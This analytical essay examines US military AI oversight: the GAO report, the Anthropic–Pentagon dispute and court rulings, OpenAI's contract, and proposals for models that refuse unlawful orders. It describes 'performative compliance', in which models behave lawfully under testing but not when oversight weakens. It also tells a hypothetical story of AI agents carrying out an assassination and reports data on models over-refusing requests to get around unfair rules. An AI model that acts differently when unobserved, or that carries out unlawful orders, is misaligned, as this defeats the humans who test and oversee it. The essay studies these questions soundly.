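The best recent evidence on the reviews comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It examines how the Pentagon has carried out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The policy is based on six tenets that the deputy secretary of defense set out in a 2021 memorandum. They call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things, but they aren't binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said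 in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memorandum is "not a department instruction".

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks in several steps. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that all ten had taken at least one step towards the oversight the tenets call for, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, while the other seven said someone would.

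Six respondents had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not. A team that looks for risks and finds some is following the guidance, so the four that found none may be the ones to worry about, rather than the six that NPR presents as a worrying sign.

GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth issued his strategy and told everyone to go faster. Its results show that checks were already patchy, but not how the strategy affected oversight.

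The department's central oversight was weaker than the projects' own. Its Responsible AI council didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and GAO found no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured it. Of the 64 lines of work the Pentagon had planned in 2022 to put the tenets into practice, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

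It is also awkward that one official, Michael, now oversees both the staff who check AI systems and the board that can waive their rules. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which includes the Responsible AI Division, under his department for research and engineering. Hegseth's strategy then made him responsible for setting up the Barrier Removal Board.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email but gave NPR no date. It hadn't done either by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier.

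A commander who orders an unlawful strike is answerable regardless of how many people staff the oversight office. But supporters of the obedient model also promise that someone will check how well it works, and GAO's evidence suggests that this happens in some cases but not others. A commander could therefore be formally accountable for relying on a system whose errors nobody was tracking.

### Who decides what is lawful

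"Any lawful use" is only partly a fixed limit. The law of war clearly forbids soldiers from shooting their prisoners, but much of it is less definite. The duty to verify a target, for instance, goes only as far as is "feasible", which depends partly on how much time the planners have. If a military decides to strike a thousand targets in a day, its lawyers could argue that only a brief check of each was feasible.

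Those lawyers work for the government that wants to carry out the strikes, and their opinions are often secret. The best-known American example of the danger dates from 2002, when Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding prisoners wouldn't violate the law against torture. The department withdrew its main opinion on torture two years later. Until then, a tool that answered every request the government's lawyers considered lawful would have helped plan the interrogations.

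Supporters reply that someone has to interpret the law, and a company's executives have no better claim to do it than the government's lawyers. The executives are no more neutral, they usually know less about the operation, and voters can't remove them. If the government's lawyers get the law wrong, courts, Congress and inspectors general should correct them. In the case of torture, Congress did so by banning cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, and the Supreme Court did so in 2006 by ruling that basic Geneva protections applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

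The reply is more convincing about who should have the last word than about whether mistakes will be caught in time. Those corrections came years after the interrogations. American courts have usually declined to review individual strikes abroad. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. Congress has GAO, which found real problems but can only recommend changes. Congress can also pass laws, but in the summer of 2026 it was still debating those on military AI. Liang adds that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut its weapons-testing office by two-thirds. The Senate's draft bill would give that office the job of testing these AI systems.

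These institutions mostly act after a strike, while a refusal or a warning comes before it. A supporter can accept this and still say that the military lawyer who already advises the commander should be the one to object beforehand, not a program that a company trained. That answer is reasonable as long as the lawyer has time to look at the target.

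## The case for limits set by the company that makes the model

The company that makes a model can object much earlier than a military lawyer reviewing a strike, by declining to sell the model for certain uses. The main argument for letting companies do this is that a developer tests its model more than anyone else does and so knows best where it fails. A developer also keeps training and selling new versions, and its reputation depends on what they do. In addition, a business can ordinarily decide what to sell.

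The developer writes these limits into the contract, so the argument for them doesn't depend on the model refusing anything. Anthropic is the obvious test case, because it kept two such limits and the Pentagon barred it from defence work.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic would not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive explained why in a public letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

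Amodei thinks autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, may prove critical to national defence. He objects to them for now because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but he says it didn't accept.

Amodei objects to surveillance because of what AI could do with data the government can already get. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine records that each reveal little into a full picture of a person's life, for millions of people. He accepts that some of this is legal, but argues that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do.

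The argument from expertise supports the weapons limit much better than the surveillance limit. Anthropic surely knows more than a general does about how often Claude misreads a document or invents a fact, but it has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a democracy should accept. During the negotiations the company also gave a technical reason for the surveillance limit, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In public, though, Amodei relied mostly on democratic values. A reader could easily accept one limit and reject the other.

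Both limits were narrow. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. An officer could use Claude to help plan an air strike without breaching either limit, as long as people chose the targets.

### How the talks broke down

The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

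From December, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft wording. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He said the company was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, after he had ordered every AI contract to include the "any lawful use" wording and newspapers had reported the quarrel. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government hasn't disputed her account. She says Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

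Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. That label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

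Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also forbade anyone who does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for payroll.

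The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than that. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a deal, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in the memo that justified the designation.

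NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes. Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, the limits had never got in the military's way. If both are right, the two sides disagreed about who gets to set the limits, not about anything the Pentagon planned to do.

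### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had invoked two supply-chain statutes, and all challenges under one of them must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. So, as Lawfare explains, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in that court and one in California, where Judge Lin heard it.

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under one of the statutes. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that disagreeing with the government isn't subversion. But Lin left the Pentagon free to switch to other vendors, and the designation under the second statute remained in force. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's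 *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI in the middle of a war. They hadn't yet decided whether the designation was legal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify it.

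By the time Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, the government's argument had changed. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't do this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves before using. The government didn't rebut any of this. It argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to hide something harmful in a future version.

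The government said it had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's restrictions, its statements to the press and two incidents. In the first, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. In the second, an Anthropic executive asked a military software contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

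Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that officials should have told the company what they suspected and let it respond first. She didn't think the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, could cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

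Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

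Katsas was describing a fear of refusals. Anthropic had only asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude in two ways, but the court accepted that a company that wants such a promise might train its next model to enforce it. That is technically possible, and a tester could miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But any developer could do the same, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried it or planned to. An early analysis in Lawfare argued that the government had some reason to worry about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

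Lin's ruling is more convincing on the facts, because she went through the government's evidence piece by piece and there was very little of it. The D.C. Circuit majority seems to have been more concerned with who should judge such a risk than with how large it is. A court can sensibly defer to the Pentagon on that question, but if the Pentagon's distrust is enough, almost any supplier that argues with it could qualify as a risk.

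Neither court said that a company must sell its model without limits, or that the Pentagon must buy a model with them. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. By early October the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

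### The terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Of Anthropic's rivals, xAI accepted the Pentagon's position most plainly, agreeing to all lawful use at any classification level. Google had agreed by February to relax its usual safeguards for military users, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" order also applies to its contracts.

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Trump's order, and published parts of it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also says its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's contract did.

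The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". It bars using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Suppose the Pentagon wanted a model to pick targets for a drone and attack them without asking an operator. Anthropic's limit would have ruled this out. OpenAI's contract would rule it out only if the law or the Pentagon's own policy required human control of that drone. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so if the drone passed, OpenAI's clause would probably allow it. The clause has some value because it gives OpenAI a contractual right to complain if the Pentagon breaks its own rules, but it adds hardly anything to the rules themselves.

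OpenAI says the Pentagon couldn't change what the contract allows by loosening its policy later, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed this claim within days. The contract's published text only partly supports it. A sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions only "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. The Pentagon could reasonably read that as whatever policy is in force at the time. Other parts of the contract may settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

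The surveillance terms are stronger, at least since OpenAI and the Pentagon added to them on 2 March. The original text banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only in line with existing law. The addition says OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and it specifically covers monitoring them with personal data the government has bought. Amodei objected to this practice and described it as legal, so OpenAI seems to have got a limit here that goes beyond the law. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

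The new terms may still allow some surveillance of Americans. They begin with "consistent with applicable laws" and forbid only intentional or deliberate surveillance. An agency that collected Americans' data while looking for foreign spies could say it wasn't surveilling Americans intentionally.

The Intercept concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. That is nearly right about weapons but too strong about surveillance, now that the contract covers purchased data.

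OpenAI relies on more than the contract. Its models run on cloud servers, not on the weapons. OpenAI says it controls and can update the filters, and that its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. It also says it isn't providing models with "guardrails off", although the Pentagon had proposed "minimal refusal rates" in a draft weeks earlier. OpenAI argues that running in the cloud makes autonomous weapons impossible. That seems overstated, since a drone with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server. Running in the cloud would rule out weapons that have to keep working when the enemy jams the link, and that ability is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

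These technical controls may matter more than the wording. OpenAI criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and Lin's findings support that criticism in Anthropic's case. She called Anthropic's restrictions "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Although Anthropic had the clearer promise, OpenAI is, by its own account, better able to detect violations.

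OpenAI may not be able to keep those means for long. In June Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable an AI system they depend on or prevent its use. A filter that OpenAI updates on its own judgement could do either. The D.C. Circuit was persuaded by the fear that a vendor might change what its model will do. That fear applies at least as well to a company that runs the filters as to one that hands over a finished model and can't change it afterwards.

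### Private companies and public decisions

Heidy Khlaaf objects that company limits let private firms decide matters that belong to states, and some on the other side of the dispute share this objection. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon that appears on the D.C. Circuit's docket. Dozens of groups and individuals supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges and several former heads of the armed services. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that takes on critical military work and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

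Michael gave the best example of Thayer's worry in a sworn declaration. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If Anthropic did propose this, it was a bad idea, because a commander shouldn't have to call a software company while missiles are in the air.

But this objection applies to the exception, not the limit. Under a fixed rule that Claude may not control autonomous weapons, nobody would need to call for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations beyond its usage policy.

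The surveillance limit is harder to defend against this objection. Amodei concedes that some of what he wants to prevent is legal, and in a democracy it is up to Congress to change the law. But a company can decline to help with something legal without forbidding it. A printer who won't print a lawful pamphlet hasn't censored it if other printers in town could. The Pentagon had other vendors, as Hegseth himself said, though Claude was then the only model on its classified networks.

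### Companies as a check on the military

Anthropic's refusal is easier to justify because other vendors exist, but for the same reason it did little to restrain the Pentagon, which had another supplier by the end of the day.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, calls private companies a "structurally insufficient check" on military AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she points out that military contractors have every reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and that the law largely protects them from paying for defects. Most will not tell their best customer that a product isn't good enough. She thinks Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons is credible because the company was arguing against its own sales. She sees the warning as a contractor reporting that its technology "wasn't fit for purpose", not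 as civilians telling soldiers what to do.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But its reputation for caution is part of what it sells. After the dispute, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in Apple's store, according to The Decoder. So refusing the Pentagon wasn't purely against the company's interest, though it's hard to believe that Amodei did it to gain app downloads.

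Crootof's main point is that the public can't count on a company to behave like this, especially after what happened to one that did. That is true even if Anthropic was entirely sincere. She would rather the Pentagon restore its own programmes for preventing civilian harm, which employed about 166 people under Biden and which Hegseth closed.

Her argument is a reason not to rely on companies alone, but it doesn't show that their limits are useless. Anthropic's stand gave the public a clear warning about reliability from a company in a position to know. It may also have helped OpenAI, which had to answer critics over the weekend and got better surveillance terms on the Monday. But a limit would constrain the Pentagon only if every capable vendor insisted on it or Congress made it law.

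### What the company can see

A company that limits how a customer uses its model needs a way to find out what the customer does with it. Anthropic had almost no way to do this. Lin's order describes a safeguard in Claude Gov that gives each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't stop an answer, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon on a classified network, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak, if at all.

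A company that wants to know how the military uses its model could ask. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, and the Pentagon then cited the question as evidence that Anthropic couldn't be trusted. Other vendors will have noticed this and may be less willing to ask.

OpenAI's cleared engineers may see more, but they work under secrecy rules, so they might be able to tell their managers about a breach but not the public. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Few companies would cut off a customer at war over an incident they might not be free to describe, especially after that customer had branded a competitor a security threat for much less.

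### Harm inside the limits

Most uses of a model will fall well inside limits like Anthropic's, and some of them will cause harm. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to summarise what is known about a walled compound, and the summary leaves out a report that part of the compound is now a clinic. A commander reads the summary and approves a strike, and patients die. The Pentagon has still kept every promise it made to Anthropic, because a person rather than an autonomous weapon chose the target, and the patients weren't Americans under surveillance.

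In June, an interviewer asked Amodei about the strike on the school in Minab. He said Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had played a part, and that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's limits.

In the clinic case, the contract gives Anthropic no grounds for complaint, and the victims' families can't learn from it who was at fault. It might even do harm if officers assume that the company has tested Claude for every use it allows. The limits do make it clearer what officials knew. If the Pentagon had used Claude in an autonomous weapon after Anthropic warned it in writing that the model wasn't reliable enough, officials couldn't later claim ignorance. There may be no such warning for the summary of the compound.

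Anthropic's best argument for its limits is that it knows better than the Pentagon how Claude fails. If that is true, it should tell the Pentagon how often Claude leaves out or invents facts in the work it permits, not only in the work it forbids. A company could do this without any say over operations by testing the model on realistic intelligence summaries, giving the customer the error rates and repeating the tests for each new version.

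The weapons limit also depends on an assumption about the permitted uses, that troops will catch Claude's mistakes when they read its summaries. Amodei argued that autonomous weapons can't be trusted to show the critical judgement that trained troops "exhibit every day", but Anthropic has no way of knowing whether those troops catch Claude's mistakes.

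## The case for models that refuse unlawful orders

Attacking enemy sailors who have abandoned ship is a war crime, but a commander could tell staff to plan such a strike without breaching either of Anthropic's contract limits. Some legal scholars think the model should refuse to help with such an order, because a soldier would have to refuse it. Anthropic gives a similar reason in the document it uses to train Claude.

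### The soldier's duty to disobey

American service members must refuse an order to violate the law of war if it is clearly illegal or if they know it is illegal. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. International lawyers call such orders "manifestly unlawful".

Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* traces the rule through several trials. The trials were about criminal liability, but much the same test decides when a subordinate must refuse. In the best-known American case, Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders when he killed 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The appeal judges rejected this defense, writing that a soldier must respond "not as a machine, but as a person". In 1921 a German court convicted members of a submarine crew over the shooting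 of survivors in lifeboats from the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*. The judges explained that subordinates can normally assume an order is legal, and lose that excuse only in the "rare and exceptional cases" where everyone, including the accused, knows the act is against the law.

The duty to refuse is narrow because subordinates usually see only part of an operation, and an army can't work if its members debate every order. The Pentagon lets subordinates presume an order is lawful unless they know otherwise, and doesn't require them to screen orders for doubtful points of law. Suppose a commander orders a pilot to bomb a bridge that civilians also use. The strike is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, but the pilot probably can't judge the harm or the gain, so the duty to refuse rarely applies in such cases. *The Discipline of Refusal*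 (Shulkitas, 2026) points out that officers have a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for harder cases.

People don't always refuse unlawful orders, even in clear cases. On 2 September 2025, US forces struck a boat they suspected of carrying drugs, then struck again and killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had ordered forces to kill everybody. It also reported that the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, called the survivors legitimate targets because they could summon other traffickers to collect them. Hegseth denied the report, and lawmakers who questioned Bradley in private said he denied receiving such an order.

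Just Security's lawyers think the United States wasn't in an armed conflict with the traffickers, so the stricter rules of human rights law applied. They add that even in a war, the possibility of rescue doesn't make shipwrecked people lawful targets. If the reported facts are right, American forces were given an order very close to the manual's example of a clearly illegal one, and nobody in the chain of command stopped it.

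American military law punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, so an officer who refuses an order risks conviction if a court-martial later decides that it was. Campbell (2026), in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, notes that troops who refused to carry out the boat strikes could face serious consequences, even though a UN expert thinks the strikes may be war crimes. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that leaders must be able to challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation.

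### Software in place of people

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry in *Law-Following AI* that the human check, though unreliable, could disappear. They focus on AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. A developer could make a loyal agent either a "law-following AI", which would serve its user but refuse to break the law, or an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever that helped the user and seemed likely to go unpunished.

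They illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents find his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a duty to disobey that order, but a president whose AI agents carry out unlawful orders would never have to ask a soldier.

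Human officials may refuse unlawful orders for reasons of their own, such as conscience or fear of prison or a lawsuit. An AI henchman obeys the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble, so a boss who expects immunity could get it to do almost anything. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI henchmen did their work, the dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate.

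O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, and to require anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes government role to show beforehand that the agent follows the law. They care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law. They don't insist that an agent obey every law perfectly, and they are open to letting it take some legal risks.

Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code, which works badly for rules full of words like "feasible". Language models can read the law as written, though early ones weren't very good at it. On the LegalBench test, GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules correctly about 82 percent of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time. Today's models are far more capable, and poor legal knowledge is probably no longer the main obstacle.

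The argument is weaker for Maven than for the president's agents, because people still approve each target and fly the aircraft, and any of them could refuse. But the Army's exercises showed that targeting takes far fewer people with Maven than it did before. Although most of the people no longer needed would never have seen an unlawful order, their absence leaves fewer people who can see how a target got onto a list and object to it.

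### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January, makes much the same argument about power. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed "many hands", and that Claude should think of itself as one of those hands. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

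They also say that Claude can act "like a conscientious objector" towards the people who legitimately instruct it. It may refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent and object strongly, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or resist if they decide to stop or retrain it. It should preferably raise doubts before it starts a task, since a half-finished task can do more harm than one never started.

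The comparison with a conscientious objector is a little misleading. In American military law, a conscientious objector opposes all war on moral or religious grounds. A soldier who refuses to shoot survivors may have no objection to war and is obeying the law. Anthropic's standard is also broader than the soldier's duty, because it depends on ethics and legitimacy as well as law. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's support for checks on power needn't depend on the law requiring them. Claude could therefore refuse a lawful order, which O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would not require it to do.

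For a military user, the rule against sabotage may matter as much as the permission to refuse. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, but a Claude that followed its constitution would not secretly do a bad job. Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that lets Claude withhold its reasons for refusing but requires it to be open that it isn't helping. An officer who got such a refusal would at least know to take the request elsewhere.

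Askell and colleagues admit that training doesn't always produce the behaviour Anthropic wants. They wrote the constitution for Claude's general-access models, and they note that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov may be one of these.

### Survivors in the water and a list of coordinates

An officer might tell a model that a boat has sunk, that two unarmed men are holding on to the wreckage, and that the commander wants them dead. The officer then asks for the best weapon to use. The order is unlawful on its face. The model doesn't need to see any intelligence or weigh the military gain, because the request contains every fact that makes the killing illegal.

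In the other case, the officer pastes in twelve sets of coordinates, all listed in a database as military sites, and asks the model to rank them by importance. One of the sites became a clinic two years ago, but nobody updated the database. Bombing it could kill dozens of patients, far more than would die in the water. The model has no grounds to refuse, because nothing in the request reveals that the site is a clinic. A human analyst who knew no more than the model would have no duty to refuse either.

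The Pentagon's rule on doubtful targets doesn't help much. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) reports that in July 2023 the Pentagon added to its manual a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". For someone who sees only the list, the only available information is the database entry, which indicates a military objective.

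A model given the coordinates could usefully prompt the officer for the date each entry was last checked, or warn that the list has no dates. Unlike a refusal, such a warning would leave the decision with the officer, and it could be right far more often.

An officer can also make the survivors request resemble the coordinates request by leaving out details. If the message calls the two men "remaining hostile personnel" or gives only a position at sea, the model can't detect that they are shipwrecked. A refusing model would stop officers who describe a crime honestly, perhaps because they don't realise it is one, but not those who take some care to hide it.

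### Limited knowledge

Askell and colleagues accept that Claude often lacks context. It can't always check what people tell it, and someone may deceive it to provoke a harmful intervention. An enemy who got false reports into a military database could try to make a barracks look like a hospital, so that the model would refuse to help attack it.

But limited knowledge is also why the human duty to refuse is narrow. The law lets a soldier who doesn't know all the facts presume that an order is lawful, and a model could work on the same presumption. It would then refuse the request about the survivors but still rank the coordinates. The presumption answers the worry that a poorly informed model would constantly obstruct lawful operations, though it wouldn't help the model catch mistakes like the clinic.

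### Refusal without conscience

The judges in Calley's case wanted soldiers to respond as people, but a model that refuses an order is still responding as a machine. No one can imprison a model for obeying an unlawful order or ruin its career for refusing one, so it seems odd to call its refusal conscience.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers can train an agent to behave as if the law binds it, whatever is going on inside it. This is surely good enough for the men in the water. A model may even have an advantage over a human service member, who could lose a pension for refusing an order.

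The more serious difficulty is that the government could remove this check quietly. People would notice if it dismissed or transferred a thousand reluctant officers, but it could remove a model's reluctance by asking for a new version, and Anthropic trains Claude not to resist retraining. Officers also differ in judgement, so at least one in a thousand might object to something the others accept, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake.

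It is also hard to know whether a refusal seen in testing will last. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal half of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal workable, because Spain and Britain already have legal forms, such as certain investment funds, that carry duties and have their own assets without being legal persons. The technical half is much less certain. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested, and others in which they ignored explicit prohibitions. The paper calls this danger "performative compliance", in which an agent acts lawfully under evaluation but stops when oversight weakens. For example, a model might refuse the survivors request in every Pentagon test and still help with it in an operation at sea.

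Hernandez Delgado also asks whether the model should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. A model that followed only the letter could look for a technicality, for instance that a man with a radio isn't wholly out of the fight. Following the spirit requires understanding what the rule is for, which takes the kind of moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to rely on less. The paper recommends monitoring after deployment and tests to catch models that obey only when watched. Both would help, but on a classified network the customer would have to do the monitoring.

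### Power over the armed forces

Whoever trains a model to refuse unlawful orders has to decide what counts as unlawful. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said during the dispute with Anthropic that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as Ford reported for DW News. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if AI refuses illegal orders, how people turn the law into working instructions becomes critical. One of the hard cases is an order that is lawful at home but breaks international law.

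O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is a more legitimate standard than a company's values because elected legislatures make it. That is a good reason to prefer their approach to Anthropic's for a military model, but someone still has to interpret the law. If the government's lawyers do it, the model will follow their advice even when it is wrong, as the 2002 advice on waterboarding was. If the developer does it, a private company's reading of the law could limit what the armed forces do.

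Congress could settle some of this. ASIS International quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks choosing values for military AI is too important to leave to the Defense Production Act, the Cold War statute that Hegseth threatened to use.

A developer would have much less power if its model refused only manifestly unlawful orders. Almost nobody disputes that soldiers may not kill prisoners, so a company that trains a model on that rule has little to interpret. Parnell's complaint becomes stronger the more a developer asks a model to judge whether civilian harm is excessive or a government is legitimate.

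### The Blind Refusal study

Even this narrow proposal depends on a model being able to tell a rule worth defending from one that isn't. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Blind Refusal*, using a model to write 1,290 short requests from people who wanted help getting around a rule. The rule was fair in some requests and obviously defective in the rest, because an illegitimate authority had imposed it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason to break it. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from landlords to governments, and 47 of the requests involved military command.

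The researchers sent these requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. A separate model classified each reply as help, flat refusal or deflection, without being shown which model had written it. Two human reviewers closely agreed with its classifications on a sample of 200 replies.

| Result | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Helped someone get around a fair rule | 4.2% |
| Helped someone get around a defective rule | 24.6% |
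| Refused or deflected on a defective rule | 75.4% |
| Refused or deflected on a defective rule when the answer needed no dangerous knowledge | 59.6% |
| Discussed whether a defective rule deserved obedience | 57.5% |

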